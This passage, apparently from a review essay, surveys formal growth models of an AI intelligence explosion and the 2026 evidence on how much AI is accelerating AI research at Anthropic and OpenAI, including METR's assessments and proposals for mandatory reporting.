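An explosion needs both efficiency and capability to improve quickly. Suppose only humans can do a share H of the research tasks. Under Tadepalli's central assumption about how well tasks substitute for one another (σ = 0.61), even unlimited AI labour can multiply research output by at most H^(−2.56). That is about 6-fold if humans are needed for half the tasks and 370-fold if they are needed for a tenth. Efficiency gains bring output closer to this limit, but only capability gains raise it, by reducing H. Without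 efficiency gains, though, greater capability just spreads the same AI workforce over more tasks.

The condition for an explosion is that two returns both exceed 1:

efficiency return = g_ν / g_R

capability return = k × s × g_h / ((1 − σ) × g_R)

Here g_R is the growth rate of research staff, 0.86 a year, and g_ν is the growth rate of efficiency, 0.92 a year. The efficiency return is therefore 1.07. It is the same kind of quantity as r, but it mainly concerns the cost of running models.

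Tadepalli measures capability by METR's time horizon, which has grown at a rate (g_h) of 1.93 a year since 2023. He attributes a share (s) of 0.46 of that growth to software. The constant k, 1.31, describes how quickly the amount of work falls as tasks get longer. At that value, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that only humans could do before. The capability return comes to 3.45.

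Tadepalli then drew the inputs at random 200,000 times from ranges that reflect the published evidence:

| Return | Central estimate | 95 per cent interval | Share of draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56 per cent |
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85 per cent |
| Lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49 per cent |

An explosion occurs in 49 per cent of draws, but he warns that this figure is not the probability of an explosion. He is more confident that efficiency is the bottleneck, because it has the lower return in 80 per cent of draws. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24 per cent for all the other inputs together.

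Small changes in the estimates move the efficiency return across the threshold. Tadepalli's rate of 0.92 combines four estimates. The most relevant one is 1.17 a year, based on the falling price of reaching a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, and using it alone would raise the return to 1.36. But he counts only staff as research input. Combining his 0.92 with Ho and Whitfill's input growth rate of 1.15, which includes compute, would lower the return to 0.80. The capability estimate depends on k, which comes from 96 tasks in METR's test suite, and those tasks may not resemble the mix of work in an AI company.

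In this model, an AI that gets better at a task it can already do counts as more efficient, so the result also doesn't mean that cheap AI matters more than clever AI. Superhuman research taste would be a gain in efficiency, but it would not show up in the price of reaching a fixed test score. Tadepalli acknowledges that the model leaves out an explosion driven by such taste. The model also leaves out experimental compute and the full automation of research.

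### Is human intelligence a limit?

If nothing could be much smarter than a human, AI could add only speed and numbers. One argument for such a limit is that a person with enough time and paper could carry out any computer program by hand, so no machine could work out anything that humans in principle cannot. Yudkowsky replies that someone unable to learn linear algebra could, given unlimited time, simulate John von Neumann on paper and still not understand linear algebra. He also argues against such a limit from human evolution.

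AI systems have already passed human researchers on some tasks. Cunningham and colleagues report that recent models generally outperform people on optimisation problems, even when the people have 8 to 40 hours, but that the models solve few complex debugging problems. This is good evidence that AI performance isn't capped at the level of an ordinary researcher, at least where a computer can score the result. It is weaker evidence that the models are more intelligent, because a model may win by trying far more solutions in the time available.

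### The missing comparison

Cunningham and colleagues think the hardest part of the feedback loop to measure is the effect of extra capability on research, and they would like a randomised trial of it. To answer Yudkowsky's question, such a trial could give some teams a stronger model and others many more copies of a weaker one, with every team getting the same compute for experiments. It would have to run long enough for a good choice of research direction to show in the results.

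## Has anyone built the formal model that the 2013 paper called for?

Researchers have built several formal models of an intelligence explosion since 2013, but none completes Yudkowsky's three steps: formalising each stance, combining the stances in one model, and weighing the possibilities against history. The models cover much of the first two steps but little of the third. Most come from growth economics, not from his paper.

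### Early models

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a simple formula in which the rate at which an AI's intelligence rises equals the optimisation power applied to it (the amount of skilled effort spent on improving it) divided by its recalcitrance (how hard it is to improve). If the AI supplies all the effort and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance is instead inversely proportional to intelligence, intelligence becomes infinite in finite time.

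Bostrom had no data for either quantity. Without separate measurements, the ratio can be made to fit any history. If effort doubles and the rate of progress stays the same, for example, the formula implies that recalcitrance doubled too. People can therefore use the formula to state their disagreement, but not to settle it.

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus built a growth model in which computers can replace other inputs, worked out which economic trends should appear as a singularity approached, and checked them against data. Productivity growth, for example, should have been speeding up, but it was not. Capital's share of income and the share of computers and software in the capital stock were both rising, but at recent rates they would have taken about a century to reach the levels his model required. Nordhaus concluded that a singularity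 was not near. His tests could miss one that began inside a few AI companies, because it would barely affect national statistics until late.

Cunningham and colleagues trace the economics of self-improving AI to *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones (who devised the Jones equation). The paper distinguishes two kinds of explosive growth. In the first, the growth rate rises without limit but output is finite at every date. This happens if machines do all the work of production while technology improves steadily. In the second, output becomes infinite by a particular date. This can happen if machines also do all the research, provided that the difficulty of finding new ideas doesn't rise too quickly.

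One task that machines cannot do may prevent both. Suppose that output depends on a hundred equally important tasks, which are complements with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. If machines do 99 of them at unlimited speed and people do the last at the old pace, output rises 100-fold and then stops growing. Sceptics and believers can use the same equations and disagree only about whether such a task exists, which is roughly what Yudkowsky hoped Step Two would achieve.

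### From a fifth of tasks to all of them

The first detailed model of how AI would take over its own development came from Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Davidson asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that could do all of them. The model works as follows:

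1. Choose the effective compute needed to train an AI that can do every cognitive task.
2. Choose how much less an AI needs to do 20 per cent of them. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a summary of the report, Davidson's best guess is 10,000 times less.
3. Fill in the requirements between those two points. If the tasks are spread evenly over the gap, every tenfold increase in effective compute automates another 20 per cent of them.
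4. Let AI do its share of the work, including research on chips and algorithms. Effective compute then grows faster, which automates more tasks.
5. Repeat until AI can do everything.

The blog post *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* reports that, in the model, the transition takes about three years and significantly superhuman AI follows within another year. The post compares this to skiing down Mount Everest, where the slope is continuous but still deadly. The model assumes that ability rises continuously with effective compute, so it can't help answer Yudkowsky's question about whether early growth would be smooth or jerky.

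The size of the gap matters a great deal. If effective compute doubled every three months with no help from AI, it would take 40 months to grow 10,000-fold and 20 months to grow 100-fold. Nobody has measured the gap, and "20 per cent of cognitive tasks" is hard to observe.

### How many years of progress fit into one?

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, modelled AI progress after AI has taken over all AI research, with progress coming from software alone. They ran many simulations with three uncertain inputs: how much faster research becomes at the moment of full automation, the return to research effort (r), and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. Their central estimate of r was 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. They defined a year of progress as what better software and more compute together have recently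 achieved in a year. They put the probability of more than three years of progress within one year at about 60 per cent, and of more than ten at about 20 per cent.

The second figure depends heavily on the assumed limit. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that software could become about 10¹² times as efficient, and that effective training compute has recently doubled every three months. A 10¹²-fold gain is about 40 doublings, or ten years of progress at that rate. If the estimate is right, software alone cannot deliver much more than ten years of progress, however high r is.

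The estimate of 10¹² is the product of two gains. Forethought supposes that training the first AI to match top human experts will take 10²⁹ operations, whereas a human brain performs about 10²⁴ while learning, so matching the brain's efficiency would be a 100,000-fold gain. It estimates, with very wide uncertainty, that a further 10-million-fold gain is possible beyond that.

Readers on LessWrong objected that the range chosen for this limit determined the result. A co-author replied that the range came from interviews about how efficiency might exceed the brain's, which other people then reviewed. He or she agreed it was "totally fair" to say that the true uncertainty was much wider than in the simulations, which would make very dramatic explosions more likely. So the probabilities of 60 and 20 per cent mostly reflect expert guesses. The model is still useful for showing which guess a critic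 would have to change, and by how much.

### Chips and factories

A software loop that fades need not be the end of the matter, because AI could also improve its hardware. Forethought separates three feedback loops and gives rough estimates for each:

| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay in each round | Chance that it accelerates alone | Room to increase effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
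| Software | AI research | Months, to train a new model | 50 per cent | 10¹²-fold |
| Chip technology | Research on designing and making chips | Many months, to refit factories and print chips | 65 per cent | 10⁶-fold |
| Chip production | Building and running chip factories | Years, to build new factories | 80 per cent | 10⁵-fold using energy captured on Earth |

The loops most likely to accelerate are also the slowest. The argument that chip production would accelerate is simple. If robots can build everything needed to make more robots, doubling their number doubles how many they can build, and any improvement in their design raises the return above 1. But each round is slow because it includes building a factory. Forethought expects AI to automate physical production last and software research first, because software research is entirely virtual and AI companies have all the data.

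Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at 75 per cent when the software and chip technology loops work together, and at 90 per cent with all three loops. These figures leave out regulation and conflict. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* defends the odds for the separate loops with purely qualitative explanations and leaves the mathematics to forthcoming work by Basil Halperin and Thomas Houlden. The odds are therefore judgements informed by data rather than outputs of a fitted model.

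The type of explosion also affects the answer to Yudkowsky's question of whether it would be local or global. Forethought expects a software explosion to concentrate power among the owners of AI chips and algorithms, most likely in the United States. An explosion that needed factories would spread power across a much wider industrial base, and might involve China and the Gulf states more.

### Loops that feed one another

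Halperin and Houlden's mathematics appeared in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026). The model covers any number of research fields, each of which can make the others more productive. It also includes an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. A matrix represents all these effects, and growth accelerates if its largest eigenvalue is above 1.

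A small invented example shows what this means. Suppose that AI does all the research on software and chips. Each entry in the matrix is the rise in the speed of improvement, measured in absolute terms, when one of the two technologies gets 1 per cent better:

| | Software gets 1 per cent better | Chips get 1 per cent better |
|---|---|---|
| Software improves faster by | 0.8 per cent | 0.4 per cent |
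| Chips improve faster by | 0.4 per cent | 0.8 per cent |

The boundary is 1 because software that is 1 per cent better and improves 1 per cent faster has the same percentage growth rate as before. If chips stay the same, a 1 per cent gain in software raises its speed of improvement by only 0.8 per cent, so its growth rate falls. The same is true of chips if software stays the same. But if both get 1 per cent better, each improves 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2 per cent faster, so both growth rates rise. This 1.2 is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix. Two loops that would each slow down alone can therefore accelerate together. If the cross-effects were 0.1 instead of 0.4, the eigenvalue would be 0.9 and growth would slow down.

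When each technology helps the other only by allowing more AI researchers to run, the condition simplifies to the two fields' values of r adding up to more than 1. (In the example, each is two-thirds.) Ho and Whitfill's laboratory estimate of r for software falls to 0.32 if a shortage of experimental compute holds research back. That is far too low for software to meet the condition alone, so chip research would need an r above 0.68. Its historical r is about 5, but that figure is the return to all the industry's research inputs, not just thinking, so the return to AI labour must be lower.

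Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress. Automating all software research and only 5 per cent of the work in other sectors produced a singularity within six years. They also found that bottlenecks do not overturn the result if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. This is consistent with Aghion and his co-authors, in whose model a hard task holds back growth only while machines can't do it. The disagreement is then about how quickly AI will learn the remaining tasks, which no growth model can determine.

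### How long does each round take?

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks most of these models make a singularity look too easy because they treat improvement as continuous, whereas real AI systems improve in steps. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), he calls the time for one trip around the feedback loop the "generation time".

Suppose an AI's ability starts at 1 and each round adds the square of its current ability. If the gains arrive continuously, ability becomes infinite in the time that one round takes. If they arrive only at the end of each round, ability goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than 3 million. This is much faster than exponential growth, but ability never becomes infinite, because each round adds a finite amount.

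A singularity therefore requires infinitely many rounds in a finite time. If the rounds last 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a year, and so on, they add up to two years, and even a fixed gain in each round produces a singularity. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, do not shrink fast enough, because their total length grows without limit.

The runaway version of Moore's law meets this condition because each doubling halves the time until the next. But if no round could take less than three months, roughly the time Forethought gives for training a leading model, the doublings would take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, then 3 months each, and growth would settle at 16-fold a year. Ord thinks it quite plausible that AI will follow a similar path, with growth accelerating as machines replace people, becoming a very fast exponential when the rounds can't get any shorter, and finally levelling off.

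Ord presents growth that is faster than exponential but never infinite as a neglected possibility. Aghion and his co-authors had already described such growth in 2017, as their first kind of explosion. Ord's contribution is to show that it is the normal result when each round takes a minimum amount of time, with a singularity as the special case.

### Does Good's argument carry?

In these models, the intelligence explosion that Good said would "unquestionably" happen is not guaranteed. Cunningham and colleagues point out that progress could fade even if AI did all the research, because ideas get harder to find or because something else becomes scarce. Good's argument needs the extra premise that the combined return is above 1, a numerical version of the thesis Chalmers identified in 2010.

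Even a return above 1 may not last. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI improves only some of the algorithms that a system needs. If a part that AI cannot improve uses half of the system's computation, perfecting everything else only doubles the system's efficiency.

A weaker version of Good's claim is easier to defend. He predicted that machines would far surpass human intelligence, not that they would become infinitely intelligent. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times as fast and the growth curve kept the same shape, each year would bring a decade of progress, with many of the same dangers.

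Most of the recent models include the number of copies of an AI but not its intelligence, so Ord calls what they describe a "labour explosion". He regards this as something of a lower bound, because the AI systems could also work on making themselves smarter. But unlimited efficiency might not bring ability in subjects where answers can't be checked automatically. Nobody has yet modelled an explosion in intelligence itself, which is what Good had in mind.

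### What is still missing

The equations have made assumptions easier to compare, as Steps One and Two required. Yudkowsky wanted Step Two to produce a large table, and Ord's paper contains half of it. The paper lists 17 possible relationships between an AI's ability and its rate of improvement, the growth that each produces, and whether that growth ends in a singularity. It lacks the other half, which is the historical evidence for and against each relationship.

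That is also the main gap in the other models. Their builders used historical data to choose some of the inputs, but none weighed many possible equations against the historical record, as Step Three required, or checked whether the method could have recovered Moore's law. Erdil and colleagues came closest by updating a wide range of values for r on data from several fields, but they used only one equation.

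The choice of equation matters because several can fit the same historical data but imply different futures. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, for example, questions whether forecasters can infer an explosion from past growth rates, given the limits on how much research can be done in parallel.

Ord goes further and argues that no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out a singularity, because the condition for one depends on the whole future course of growth. A return above 1 would still show that progress is now feeding on itself, and people could act on that without knowing whether growth eventually reaches infinity. Ord also suggests tracking how the return changes and how short the rounds can become, and thinks it may be good policy to make leading AI companies report their generation times.

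## How much does AI now speed up AI research?

In 2013 nobody could observe AI systems improving AI. Since early 2025 AI systems have taken over a growing share of the work inside the companies that build them, and those companies and a few outside evaluators now publish measurements. Some are counts of the code AI writes or the tasks it completes, and a few track how quickly the resulting models improve. Only the improvement of the models bears directly on the return to cognitive reinvestment, although counts of code give the most impressive numbers.

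### Code written

AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's approved code in January 2025 and over 80 per cent by May 2026, according to Chan and colleagues. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

Writing eight times as much code does not mean doing eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the work. If a researcher used to spend half her time on coding and AI made her coding eight times as fast, she would get through her work about 1.8 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, she could only double her pace. When coding is faster, people are also tempted to try ideas they would not previously have thought worth coding.

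OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) warns that amounts of code are easy to collect but hard to interpret. It reports that by mid-August the company's agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of its research staff. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), a proposal for better measures, argues that any such ratio will be inflated from now on, because AI agents work so fast and consume so much. OpenAI's researchers were also running more experiments each than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, but its supply of compute had grown too, so the increase can't all be credited to the agents.

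### Tasks completed

A controlled trial is better evidence than a count, because it shows what people would have done without AI. In early 2025, METR had 16 experienced open-source developers do a random selection of their own tasks with AI and the rest without it. They took 19 per cent longer with AI, yet afterwards they believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster. Later data suggested that AI had begun to save time, but METR found the trial hard to repeat because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI and held back the tasks they thought it would help with most.

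The developers' mistake matters because most later productivity figures are self-reported. Technical workers put their gains at 1.4 to 2 times in a METR survey published in May 2026. Anthropic's staff reported a speed-up of roughly four times in April, when the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, and more recently an informal figure of about 12 times with its internal models. Reviewing an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) judged that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It criticised the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions, and noted that people are bad at answering such questions. The size of these gains is therefore doubtful, but the upward trend is more believable because a constant tendency to exaggerate would not produce it.

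Companies also track how much work their agents complete. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46 per cent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March.

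Those averages hide large differences. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded on 79 per cent of requests to monitor a training run but failed on 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for the systems that serve finished models. In OpenAI's September data, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. Researchers also choose which tasks to give the agents, so the success rate could be rising partly because they have learned what to ask for, although they seem to be asking for harder tasks.

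### Time horizons

METR avoids that problem by giving every model the same tasks. It measures a model's time horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time, and determines how long tasks are by timing programmers it hires to do them. One example, according to Understanding AI, is speeding up a program for testing trading strategies, which takes a person about eight hours.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, 20 November 2026) finds that the length of tasks AI models can complete half the time is doubling about every 3.6 months. This horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, which is 2.6 more doublings. If the trend holds, models will reach that length by about September 2027.

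That forecast covers only tasks whose answers a computer can check. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best where success is quick to confirm, so the tasks that are easiest to measure are also the easiest to train models on.

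The measured pace also depends somewhat on the test. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared seven models that METR had scored on two versions of its task suite. A doubling of the time horizon on the older version corresponded to about a 2.3-fold increase on the newer one. A trend that combines scores from both versions may therefore show a change of pace caused by the switch in tasks.

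### Progress made

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct measurement of the loop so far. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

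Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) sets out the public evidence. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

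METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up, although other factors probably helped to start it in late 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Some public evidence supports the factor of two, but readers can't check METR's guess that AI caused most of it.

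If AI has doubled overall progress, it must have increased researchers' labour by much more. Cotra (2026) works this out in stages in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

1. Capability depends on software and training compute. If compute grows no faster than before, software has to improve more than twice as fast to double the overall pace. Allowing for doubt about METR's estimate, she uses a range of 2 to 3 times.
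2. Finding better software takes both labour and experiments. If the two have equal weight and experimental compute has not sped up, labour must have risen by the square of that number, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so labour has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. She therefore puts the present gain at about 10 times.

Her result is close to the 12-fold figure that Anthropic's staff report, but the agreement depends on weighting compute and labour equally. With Ho and Whitfill's weight of two-thirds on compute, the second step requires cubing instead of squaring, and labour must have risen 8- to 27-fold before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find.

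The same reasoning tests the claim that a shortage of experimental compute would stop the feedback. If compute and labour were as hard to substitute as the sceptics' strongest version assumes (σ = 0.5, with compute weighted at two-thirds), unlimited labour could speed up research only 1.5 times. A gain of 2 to 3 times from AI labour would rule out that value of σ, but not a value of 0.83, where the ceiling is nearly 8 times. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) similarly concludes that the report refutes the strong bottleneck views he has seen economists endorse but leaves open a bottleneck that appears later, which he had always thought more plausible.

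### Is the acceleration self-sustaining?

AI could double the pace of research without starting an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if it would continue without any growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. Today all of those are growing quickly. Their condition is a product of three elasticities:

(return to research) × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to software efficiency) > 1

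They put r, the return to research, at 1 because software efficiency and research input have each roughly tripled every year. The last term is about 6.5 when capability is defined as e^ECI, so a 1 per cent gain in software efficiency raises capability by about 6.5 per cent. For the loop to sustain itself, that rise has to increase research effort by more than 1 per cent, so the middle term must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. That means one more ECI point has to make research about 15 per cent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have passed the threshold if switching to the newer model had raised its research productivity by that much.

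Cunningham and colleagues have almost no direct evidence for the middle term, so they estimated it from staff surveys. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, AI's effect on engineers' productivity was not clearly above zero. If AI now makes staff four times as productive, each point raised productivity by about 9 per cent, since 1.09 to the power of 16 is about 4. Productivity would have had to rise roughly tenfold to meet the threshold throughout. They conclude that the loop does not yet sustain itself, but that it is getting stronger.

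The threshold is less firm than the calculation suggests. It moves a lot with the rate of software progress, for which published estimates differ widely. The next table keeps their figure for research input and changes only that rate:

| Annual gain in software efficiency | Return to research | Productivity gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1-fold | 0.68 | 23 per cent |
| 3-fold (their choice) | 1.0 | 15 per cent |
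| 6-fold | 1.6 | 9 per cent |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7 per cent |

Cunningham and colleagues list an estimate of tenfold, which would put the loop over the threshold. But research input may have grown faster than they assumed. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had risen 100-fold in six months. If running agents made up 5 per cent of research spending and grew at that pace for a year, research input would grow about 4.5-fold instead of threefold. The return to research would then fall to 0.73, and the threshold would rise to 21 per cent.

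The estimate of 9 per cent is probably too high for the period it covers. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold speed-up is very likely exaggerated. A twofold gain, the top of METR's survey range, would give 4 per cent per point. The survey was also about people's own work, whereas research effort includes experiments. If labour has a weight of one-third, a fourfold gain in labour raises total effort only 1.6-fold, which would give 3 per cent per point.

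However, 9 per cent is an average over 16 points, and whether the loop is now self-sustaining depends on the latest ones. Staff estimates at Anthropic have roughly tripled since April. Taken at face value, that increase would meet the 15 per cent threshold if the company's models had gained no more than about seven points since then. With labour weighted at one-third, the limit would be only two or three points, and Anthropic is improving its models so fast that they have probably gained more. The loop therefore probably still does not sustain itself, but these inputs are weak, and a change in any one of them could reverse that conclusion.

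### Data that only the companies have

Cunningham and colleagues list the data that would replace the guesses. Most of it exists, or could exist, only inside AI companies:

| Missing quantity | What is public | What they ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Software progress since 2024 | Outsiders' uncertain estimates of training compute | Training compute of each model, and efficiency at several scales |
| Growth of research input | Rough staff numbers, and compute spending for single years | Annual research spending, with a price index to separate growth in inputs from changes in cost |
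| Compute for running AI researchers | Almost nothing | Spending by research area, over time |
| Effect of a better model on research | Surveys and benchmarks | A randomised trial, and records of how AI performs on real training problems |
| Tasks AI still does badly | Mixed findings on ideas and execution | Open-ended interviews with research staff |

The list is a modern version of Yudkowsky's request for growth curves. As with Intel's chips in 2013, the investment is harder to measure than the output, because anyone can test a released model but few people know what went into it. The 2013 plan expected a few scholars to work from public history, whereas the new one needs cooperation from competing companies.

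Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report such data in a standard form to officials and independent auditors. Besides the returns to research and its bottlenecks, the reports could cover AI's share of research contributions, how people oversee internal systems, and incidents involving those systems. OpenAI says that it and other companies should have to track their progress towards self-improvement publicly. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist has also called for mandatory safety rules and a voluntary slowdown.

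*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* proposes measuring control instead of productivity. It would add up the delays from an agent's action to an automated warning, from the warning to a review, and from the review to a remedy. Companies would also report how far agents choose research questions, which decisions must stay with people, and how they stop those people from approving whatever an agent proposes. A company could score well on these measures while its research sped up greatly, so they complement the economic ones.

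The strongest objection to publishing the economic data, suggested by Anthropic's redactions, is that details of how a company speeds up its research might help competitors do the same, which would add to the acceleration that the reports are meant to reveal. Confidential reporting to auditors would reduce this danger, but the public would then have to trust the auditors, as it now has to trust METR. When access is voluntary, a company can also limit what auditors check. Midway through METR's assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety.

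### Early signs

These measurements bear on Yudkowsky's question of whether an AI less capable than a human could start an intelligence explosion. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet do major work by itself in the most important stages of training, although Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life". People still choose the priorities. If METR is right about the cause, systems with these weaknesses have already produced most of a doubling in the pace of progress. That would show that an AI can speed up its own development before it matches a good researcher in every respect, but not that it could keep the acceleration going without people.

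It is hard to tell how steeply AI improves near human level because it is reaching that level at different times in different tasks. Models already match or beat skilled people on many coding and optimisation problems, but METR finds their designs for new evaluations useless. Scores show no general slowdown as models pass people on particular tasks. METR's baseline rate of progress is also fast, since it is measured from just before the acceleration that Epoch AI dates to April 2024. But the smooth trends come from tasks whose results can be checked, and they are weak evidence of how steeply research judgement will improve.

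Anthropic's policy sets a formal warning threshold, which is met when capabilities progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the same document expressed less certainty, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Cotra thinks Anthropic has now crossed it.

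A threshold based on a rate gives late warning, because establishing the rate takes months of scores and people can dispute the baseline. Outsiders may notice an acceleration even later, because they see only the released models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic's public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and no change of pace, but that its unreleased models rule this out. Informed people had not expected the result. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, for example, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

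### How much time remains?

Mowshowitz writes that METR's assessment of Anthropic led many people to expect faster progress. He puts the measured speed-up several months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid progress published in 2025, and says a naive extrapolation could leave less than a year before AI fully takes over its own improvement. Cotra's naive extrapolation has superintelligence arriving within a year if the acceleration compounds. That is much sooner than most outside researchers, including the *AI 2027* team, had projected.

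Both extrapolations start from METR's estimate for Anthropic, so they do not independently confirm it. If the true speed-up is 1.3 times, or AI caused much less of it than METR believes, there is much less support for the change. OpenAI has a later target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher, but that is a company goal, not a prediction of when someone will first succeed.

Extrapolating the companies' own data also points to 2027, but not very precisely. Mowshowitz quotes a forecast by Benjamin Todd, based on Anthropic's internal figures, that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that the research may be close to fully automated by the end of the year. Extending the rise from 1 to 26 per cent in five months gives 90 per cent by early January 2027 on an S-shaped curve, or by September 2027 on a straight line. Both estimates assume that the remaining work is no harder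 to automate than the work AI has already taken over, which is unlikely if what remains is mostly choosing research directions.

Davidson now thinks it much more likely than he did that AI will soon do all AI research, but only moderately more likely that progress will then accelerate on a fixed stock of chips. Better models have produced more research labour than he expected, but he has learned little about whether compute will become the bottleneck later. Full automation could therefore come early even if the feedback loop it starts then weakens.
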